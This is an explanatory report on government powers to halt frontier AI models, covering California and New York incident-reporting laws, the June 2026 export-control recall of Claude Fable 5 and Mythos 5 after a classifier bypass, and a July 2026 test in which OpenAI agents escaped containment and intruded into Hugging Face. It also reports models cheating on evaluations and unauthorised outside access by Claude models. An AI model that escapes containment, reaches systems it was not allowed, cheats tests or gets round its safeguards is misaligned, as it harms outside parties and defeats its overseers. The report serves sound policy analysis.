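# Risks of giving governments the power to stop frontier AI models

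## Powers to stop an AI model, and notices that one is dangerous

A halt power is a government's legal authority to prevent, suspend or reverse the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Governments have long held comparable authority over aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, but authority of this kind over AI models is new and still rare. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI laws, technical standards and company policies and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Only one binding provision, an article of the European Union's AI Act, covers the general-purpose models on which chatbots and other products run. The US Congress had passed no such law by October 2026, when Perez finished the survey. Nevertheless, in June 2026 a US government export-control order led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw two models.

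Developers have begun to warn governments about their own models. Whether a government should be able to respond to such a warning with a binding order is disputed, and Anthropic is a party to that dispute and argues for a position in it.

### Frontier models, release and internal use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and lawmakers need a test for which models qualify. California's SB 53 uses computing power. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations of training, including any later fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 summary of its legislative proposal, sets it at 10^25 operations, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026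 uses ability instead. According to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, security agencies are to set the threshold with classified tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. Computing power is easy to count in advance but is a poor guide to what a model can do. Ability tests measure the danger more directly, but nobody can run them until the model exists.

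Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it. SB 53 doesn't count giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it. A developer can release a model by keeping it on its own servers and answering requests over the internet, or by publishing its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with enough computing power can then use the published weights to run a private copy.

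A power to stop only the release of a model would not cover dangers that arise while the developer keeps it inside the company. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also asks for safeguards on high-risk internal uses, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives the possibility of theft before release as a reason to regulate development as well. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

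### Who sends danger notices, and to whom

A danger notice is a report to a government that a model has crossed a danger threshold or caused a serious incident. Companies mostly set these thresholds themselves, in published safety frameworks built on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. If tests show that a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological or nuclear weapon, the developer promises to add security, limits on use and monitoring. These commitments cover safeguards, and companies differ on notifying governments.

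Google aims to share information with the "appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both conditions must hold, so a model can reach the level without notice to authorities if Google considers the risk mitigated. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, keeps the option of notifying authorities or temporarily shutting systems down, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), an advocacy group's review of company policies. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company writes a risk report every three to six months for its board and for the trust that oversees it, and publishes a redacted version that officials and the public can read.

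Legal reporting duties cover incidents more than thresholds. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York will have a similar duty from January 2027. In the European Union, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises those models. Companies can also sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risks are unacceptable, but Perez points out that each signatory decides whether its own model's risks are unacceptable.

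### Four forms of halt power

After the June 2026 recall, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that the United States still had not settled who should decide, what evidence should justify the decision, or how the public would know that it was right. The answers depend heavily on the form of the power. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries on their capacity to control AI, gives separate scores for approval rules, powers of suspension and withdrawal, and whether an authority has intervened since 2024. This section distinguishes four forms of the power, which differ in who decides, who bears the burden of delay, and the trigger, meaning the finding that allows an authority to act and the standard of proof for it.

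Under pre-release approval, a developer may not release a model until an authority permits it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the US agencies that certify aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors as templates. The developer makes a case that the product is safe, and the agency decides whether to clear it. The agency can withhold approval without finding the model dangerous, because it is enough that nobody has yet shown it to be safe. Any doubt therefore counts against release, and the model stays unreleased while the agency decides, which hurts the developer and its would-be customers. The US executive order of June 2026 disclaims any requirement of this kind, though the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, contends that the administration has since created one in practice.

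A time-limited hold gives the authority a fixed period in which to examine a model. The period starts when the developer submits the model, whatever the model can do, and when it ends the developer may go ahead unless the law lets the authority turn the hold into a block. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework in which the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If the Center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The Institute judged that such a requirement constrains developers only in proportion to the testers' capacity. The developer can plan for the delay, but the public bears the risk of whatever the testers did not get to. The June order contains a voluntary hold, which the White House cut from 90 days in the draft to 30.

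A recall is an order withdrawing a model that is already in use. In the EU, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the American case, the Commerce Department made the decision. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it most likely used a type of letter that imposes an export licence requirement at once, with no public consultation (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A recall requires some evidence of danger, but how strong that evidence must be varies a great deal, and Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless". Waiting to order a recall leaves people exposed to possible harm from the model, while ordering one hurts the developer and users who have come to rely on it. Car regulators use the word "recall"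 more loosely. When the US road-safety agency recalled two million Teslas in 2023, the remedy was a software update, and every car stayed on the road.

A judge can issue an injunction only if a claimant, such as an attorney general or an injured person, asks for one and shows a breach of existing law. US courts do not grant preliminary injunctions on a mere possibility of irreparable harm. The AI system normally keeps running while the parties argue, so the people exposed to it bear any harm it does in the meantime. Perez considers courts too slow and too dependent on claimants coming forward to deal with small, scattered harms, and least suited to a catastrophe that unfolds faster than a court can act. Judges also undo stops that others have ordered. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil blowout, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months, and a federal court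 blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect.

None of the four forms can bring back weights once a developer has published them. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early plan for dealing with dangerous models after release, depends entirely on the developer keeping control over access. Copies of weights spread quickly, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise. The US Federal Trade Commission faced a smaller version of the problem in 2021, when it ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete models trained on its users' faces and had to rely on the company's sworn statement as proof. A recall or an injunction can bind a model's publisher while leaving every downloaded copy running. Approval and holds come early enough to prevent publication, but they bind only developers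 within the government's reach, and they fail if someone steals or leaks the weights first.

### Two kinds of error

Anyone with the power to halt AI models can stop a safe one or fail to stop a dangerous one. Perez illustrates both errors with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button; he died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button for no reason, and a sudden stop can injure people.

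Officials deciding whether to stop an AI model have a harder job than the riders did, because they can't see the danger directly. They have to judge it from test scores, expert opinions, and perhaps reports of a safeguard bypass, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. The trigger sets how strong this evidence must be before officials can act. If the law accepts weaker evidence, officials will stop more of the dangerous models, but also more safe ones that look similar.

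A government deciding whether to stop a model should compare the expected harm from each possible mistake. Let p be the probability, on the evidence, that the model is dangerous, M the harm from letting a dangerous model through, and S the harm from stopping a safe one. Stopping does less harm on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × S, which is the same as p being greater than S / (S + M). If a missed danger would do 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, any chance of danger above 1% justifies stopping. If the two harms are equal, the chance must be above 50%. People who agree on the evidence about a model can therefore still disagree about stopping it, because they judge the size of these harms differently.

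The standards for restricting a model differ in how much evidence they require. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted internal work on a model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability, which is a low bar. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published alongside the company's proposal, would require a positive finding. It proposes letting the government block a model found to present "unacceptable risks" in light of an outside assessment. The form of the power also determines what happens in doubtful cases. If a model needs approval, it stays off the market while doubts remain. If the government needs an injunction, the model keeps running. A hold keeps the model off the market until a deadline, after which it can be released.

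Reducing both errors together requires better evidence, and for now the evidence is weak. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Perez cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations.

Failures to stop a harmful system are also more likely to be recorded than needless stops. Perez used two AI models to code reports from a public database of AI incidents and kept 1,213 of them. In 972, nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those, a stop was possible in principle but some necessary element was missing, and in 506 of the 632 that element was legal authority rather than technology. These figures suggest that missed stops are common, but the database collects things that went wrong, so it will seldom include a harmless system that an authority halted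 for no good reason. Most of the entries concern deepfakes, defamation and similar harms, which are very different from frontier models in the wrong hands. Among the autonomous systems in the set, the missing element was usually technical.

### The objections, and the case for binding authority

Opponents of halt powers warn of political abuse and regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its rules come to serve the companies regulated. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects both, and says officials with a veto will punish companies they dislike. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) predicted that Anthropic would face a related charge, that it wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Opponents also warn of arbitrary delay, since an agency with no clear standard or deadline can hold a model for as long as it likes. The agency may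 also lack the information to judge the model well.

The third objection is that secrecy takes decisions out of open politics and may drive business and research elsewhere. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how officials who work from classified thresholds remove the question of who may use a model from open politics. Companies, researchers and foreign customers may respond by going elsewhere. The fourth is that a government can halt only the developers within its reach, so each halt may shorten their lead over foreign rivals. The White House postponed signing the June order over concern for American competitiveness, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The last is that a halt can block a release that would have made people safer, because a model that helps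 attackers find flaws in software also helps defenders repair them.

The opposing argument is that a danger notice is worth little if its recipients can't act on it. Amodei holds that disclosure rules, which Anthropic had supported, are no longer enough now that the risks have arrived, and that governments need the power to block or reverse a release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, who wrote that the voluntary June order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead".

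## Notices without power to act: California, New York and the Hugging Face intrusion

A developer that sends a danger notice already knows about the danger and can hold the model back without telling the government. The notice therefore prevents harm directly only if officials can do something that the developer won't. When a company goes ahead despite a known danger, or thinks the danger is smaller than officials do, officials need the authority to overrule it.

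A company that holds back alone may lose customers to rivals that don't, and some companies make their promises depend on what rivals do. Perez notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to delay "as needed" in only two of its three scenarios for competitors' behaviour. A halt power over every developer would ease the pressure to go ahead, at least among companies in the same country. People outside a company also have no say in its decision. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, for example, never agreed to the OpenAI test that led to the intrusion of July 2026.

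Supporters also argue that the power has to exist beforehand, because a legislature can't pass a law quickly enough once a model is doing serious damage. Without it, officials are likely to use whatever existing law they can, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026. Just Security's essay on that episode suggests that ad hoc swings are "no way to exercise state power" and that the country needs a more stable system. A statute can define what triggers the power, set a deadline and provide an appeal, which would restrain officials as well as companies. Opponents can answer that officials would still be able to improvise with other laws.

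### What developers must report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three count only if harm has already happened: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or a model's escape from control. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

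Lawmakers deliberately made the definition this narrow. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the bill's final hearing, lists changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The changes limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

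The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's definitions, but it gives developers less time to send notices and gives the recipient somewhat more to do.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
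| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same |
| What the recipient may do | Review the report, pass it to other parts of government, publish anonymous yearly totals | The same, and make rules that add reporting duties |
| Top fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Neither recipient can order a developer to stop anything. Large developers face fines for failing to report, making misleading statements, or breaking their own published safety frameworks. The last gives some legal force to a company's promise to hold back a dangerous model, but the company writes that promise and may change it if it publishes its reasons. Unless its framework says otherwise, a developer that reports an incident on time can keep selling the model and comply with both laws. The fines apply only to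 companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

Neither law requires a notice merely because a model has crossed a danger threshold. The closest requirement is that large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments for a model they are about to release, but they can wait until the day of release. New York also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the new office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for breaking that rule.

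Perez's survey shows that laws rarely combine a duty to report incidents with a power to act on the reports. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, does so in a single article. Developers must tell the authorities about a serious incident, and the authorities can then require them to suspend or recall the system. The only American one among the seven instruments with binding stop rules is California's AI Transparency Act, and its rule concerns labels. A company that licenses out an image generator or similar system must revoke the licence within 96 hours if it knows that the licensee has disabled the system's ability to mark its output as AI-made. California has no similar rule for withdrawing a system after a critical safety incident.

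### The bans that lawmakers gave up

Both states came close to going further. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to be able to shut down a model, its training run and every derivative under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could have ordered a shutdown alone, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. The ban would have made an injunction much easier to get, because an injunction requires a breach of law and a dangerous release would have been one.

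Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) first notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, which he wrote could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also criticised it for applying strict standards to basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. He did not oppose binding rules as such, and wrote that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

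Newsom's later choices make it doubtful that scope decided his veto. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also concentrates on the largest models, because it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies above the revenue line. But it leaves out the release ban, the shutdown duty and the state board that SB 1047 would have created. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, amid concern that it would hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

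New York's ban got further. The RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reported that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by the technology industry. She signed the original text in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it the next year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the result as largely California's text plus several of New York's provisions. The amending act, signed in March 2026, repealed the article containing the ban.

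Lawmakers in both states therefore removed the bans during political negotiations, before any court had to decide what "unreasonable risk" meant. A developer would have had to apply that phrase to its own model before release, with no set level of evidence, and an attorney general could have read it more strictly afterwards. A clearer trigger might have solved this problem without removing the bans.

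### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. According to Perez, about 1,200 AI agents took part. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another inside a closed test environment, but they got out, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it with its own security team and AI agents, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own test four days later and made it public on 21 July. According to Perez, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion, and only its source remained unknown during those four days. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on a California congressman's website, instead describes the agents as roaming the internet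 unchecked for that time. OpenAI at first described a single stray system, but in late August its technical report and an independent investigation found that hundreds of agents were involved.

A halt power would have done little during those four days, because no government knew which company to send an order to. Hugging Face could protect itself without an order. Once OpenAI knew, an authority could usefully have told it to suspend similar tests, keep its records, and show that its containment worked before resuming them. No American law written for AI gave any authority that power. The EU's power over general-purpose models concerns their availability on the market, so it is poorly suited to a test inside a company. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would create such a power in the United States.

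It is unclear whether a law like SB 53 required OpenAI to report the intrusion. Neither account mentions deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion, so the only category that might fit is a model that deceives its developer. The test measured skill at cyberattacks and was not designed to provoke an escape, which points towards a duty to report. But the behaviour would also have to show materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would make that judgment first. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't use one to find out whether OpenAI filed a report.

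The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would widen the duty to report but would not add a power to stop models. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones.

The episode is a stronger argument for authority over internal testing than for authority over releases. It also shows that a notice can be useful even when nobody is obliged to act on it. According to the opinion piece, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests without an order from any government. The review found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. The piece says the models had internet access because of a vendor's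 mistake.

### How often authority is what is missing

In Perez's incident data, legal authority was the missing element in just over half of the incidents that nobody stopped. Agencies and other executive bodies ordered 58 of the 241 stops and courts ordered 41, which suggests that authority can be effective. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34, and built-in technical cutoffs, the nearest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

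However, people who have the power to stop a system do not always use it. They used it in only about four in ten of the incidents where a stop was available, and did not use it in the other 340.

Agentic systems pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. In 35 incidents involving them, a stop was possible but absent, and the missing element was technical in 30 and legal in five. For systems that merely return an output, the missing element was legal in 87% of cases. This weakens the claim that authority is what governments lack, because a legal order may achieve least against the systems that most worry advocates of halt powers. An agent may run on several companies' equipment at once. Perez counts at least six places where someone could interrupt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and finds no law or standard that provides for acting at several of them together.

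The agentic figures are too small to settle the question. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involve software agents like the ones in OpenAI's test, while fifteen involve vehicles and eight involve robots. The data end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. The legal gaps are also open to dispute. The two AI models that coded the incidents for Perez agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop was feasible. The coding rules also treated deepfakes and similar content as lacking a legal remedy. Perez concedes that a reader could count many of those cases as technical, since nobody can reliably screen such content in advance.

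### Would a halt power silence the notices?

Opponents of halt powers can reply that companies would report less if the state could respond to a report by taking a model off the market. A developer now risks little by filing a report under SB 53, because the state keeps it confidential and must consider trade secrets before passing it on. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the smallest that faces the fines, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the top fine for a first concealed incident. If one model brought in all of that revenue, a month-long halt would cost about $40 million.

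A company could also avoid having to report an incident by not testing for it. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and a developer that hasn't run the test has no such grounds. Both laws try to limit this by requiring large developers to publish how they assess their models and to follow what they publish.

Events in June 2026 gave companies some reason to be wary of speaking up. After the government acted against Anthropic's models, Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows", according to an essay in Just Security. The essay also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. If that is right, the government can act against a model even when its developer has sent no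 notice about it, so staying silent protects companies less than it seems to.

A halt power could do more harm than good if it led developers to report far fewer dangerous models. In this example, which uses invented numbers, reporting would have to fall by about two-thirds before that happened. Suppose that 100 models turn out to be dangerous. Without a halt power, developers report 80 of them and agree to hold back 20% of those, which stops 16 models. With a halt power, officials stop 60% of the models that developers report. They would stop 48 if developers still reported 80, and only 16 if reporting fell to about 27.

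Let r be the chance that a developer sends a notice about a dangerous model, and let a be the chance that someone acts on it, with the subscript 0 for a world without the power and 1 for a world with it. The power increases the number of dangerous models stopped if r₁ × a₁ is greater than r₀ × a₀, which holds as long as reporting falls by a proportion smaller than 1 − a₀/a₁. That limit depends on how much more often officials with the power would act than companies would act voluntarily, not on how much companies reported to begin with.

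The power to stop models adds much less if companies usually cooperate anyway. Suppose half the notices already lead to a voluntary halt and the other numbers stay the same. Then 40 models are stopped without the power, and its benefit disappears if reporting falls by about one-sixth, from 80 to 67. So someone who trusts companies to act on their own warnings has much more reason to worry about reduced reporting than someone who does not.

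The danger is smaller if officials have other ways of finding out about dangerous models. Suppose that testers, employees or victims tell them about 30% of the dangerous models that developers keep quiet about. Without the power to halt models, officials would hear about 86, and about 17 of those (20%) would be held back. With the power, even if developers stopped reporting completely, officials would hear about 30 and stop 18 of them (60%). The power would therefore stop more dangerous models at any level of reporting, which makes it important to protect employees who speak up. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report serious dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority, though lawmakers removed contractors from that protection.

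The example leaves out two points against the power to stop models. Officials would stop some safe models by mistake, and a notice can be useful even if it doesn't stop a model, as OpenAI's disclosure evidently helped Anthropic find problems of its own. If each notice were as valuable as a 20-point increase in the chance of stopping a dangerous model, the power in the first version of the example would no longer be a net benefit once reporting fell by half.

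### The cost of waiting

Legislators could wait to see whether voluntary action is enough, but Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may no longer be able to restrain AI by the time they decide to. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists fifteen ways they could lose the ability and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. The five include continued progress in training methods and the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

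The argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but running the finished model may take only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which is easy to copy, so a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Control is therefore much easier before training than afterwards. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and recommends acting early, while the measures that would keep the option open are still relatively easy to take.

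Progress in training methods would also undermine the state laws. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take a tenth of that in about two years at the slower rate, or in about seven months at the faster one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both apply only above 10^26 operations, so a developer could eventually build a model as dangerous as those covered today without having to notify anyone. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

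The plan Barnett analyses would ban training above a set amount of computing power, move AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict some research, and have countries check one another's compliance. A power over releases alone would do none of this, so Barnett's argument doesn't directly support one. Some of the groundwork, such as tracking chips, can also be done without a power to stop any particular model.

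The argument does bear on recalls, because a recall becomes harder to order as more people rely on a model. Barnett counts society's dependence on AI among the things that make restraint politically difficult. A legislature that waits for clear evidence of danger may find that the model already has hundreds of millions of users. If it acts early, officials may misuse the power before anyone has shown that it was needed. The legislature can repeal a halt power that works badly, although officials who benefit from it will have reason to defend it.

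## The recall of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after release, the first US recall of a frontier model. Anthropic said it had already deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. The government acted about a day after a danger notice, as supporters of halt powers would want. But it and Anthropic disagreed about how much danger there was, and the settlement that restored the models did not resolve that disagreement.

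### From release to return

Anthropic had restricted an earlier Mythos model since April because it could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. Vetted organisations could use it through Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing flaws before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 US partners and added about 40 more. The government then approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 to that list.

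The last additions damaged officials' trust. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

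On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model but Fable has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like harmful cyber work. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way to bypass the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called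 senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that put both models under export controls. By about 10 pm, it had taken them offline for every customer.

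Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported, but Fable remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the letter. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

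### How a ban on foreigners reached everyone

Public rules usually set which goods need an export licence. An "is informed" letter lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has fairly regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it publishes a wider rule. Those letters concern specific customers, whereas the letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) demands a licence before any transfer "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

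A foreign person, for this purpose, is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving such a person controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to their home country. The order therefore covered customers abroad, foreign students and workers in the United States, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that those employees might include researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

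Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Since the order took effect immediately, it could comply only by shutting everyone out. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that users can easily disguise their location and that an American could pass the model's answers to a foreigner. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built identity checks and kept the models available to Americans.

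Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to an export-control expert cited by the Miami Herald, the Commerce Department had never used this power. The other is a regulation aimed at goods that may reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about such users, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

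It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

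Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates a reply based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this, so the department could argue that access gradually gives the technology away. The essay answers that export rules already tolerate a similar risk. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form that computers run, doesn't count as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

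No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the government lifted the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An order that lasts less than three weeks can do all its damage before a judge considers its legality.

### What the bypass exposed

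David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, set out the government's case on X on 13 June. He said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the bypass, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Officials also complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic replied in public and through unnamed sources.

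| Point in dispute | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Anthropic knew that a bypass was possible and released Fable anyway | It told officials about the release in advance and received explicit approval |
| Seriousness | The bypass opened up Mythos's cyber abilities and could help make a working cyber weapon | It exposed a few minor flaws, already known, that weaker public models also find |
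| Response | Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the problem |
| Access from China | Mythos had reached an organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party | Anthropic ended that organisation's access without any threat of controls |

Some of these accounts are compatible, since officials could have approved Fable on the evidence they had on 9 June and changed their minds when Amazon's report arrived. Anthropic fairly clearly did not want to withdraw the model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily, and the company said publicly that a narrow bypass should not be cause for a recall. It is less clear whether Anthropic refused to fix the bypass, because it had a new classifier ready by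 the end of the month but could hardly have trained and tested one in 90 minutes.

The best evidence of how dangerous Fable was comes from comparing it with other models. Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

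Anthropic is an interested party, but outside experts reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic gave her, and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, spoke to technical staff involved in the dispute. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that Fable could demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, but that only the Mythos models could turn the demonstration into a fully autonomous attack.

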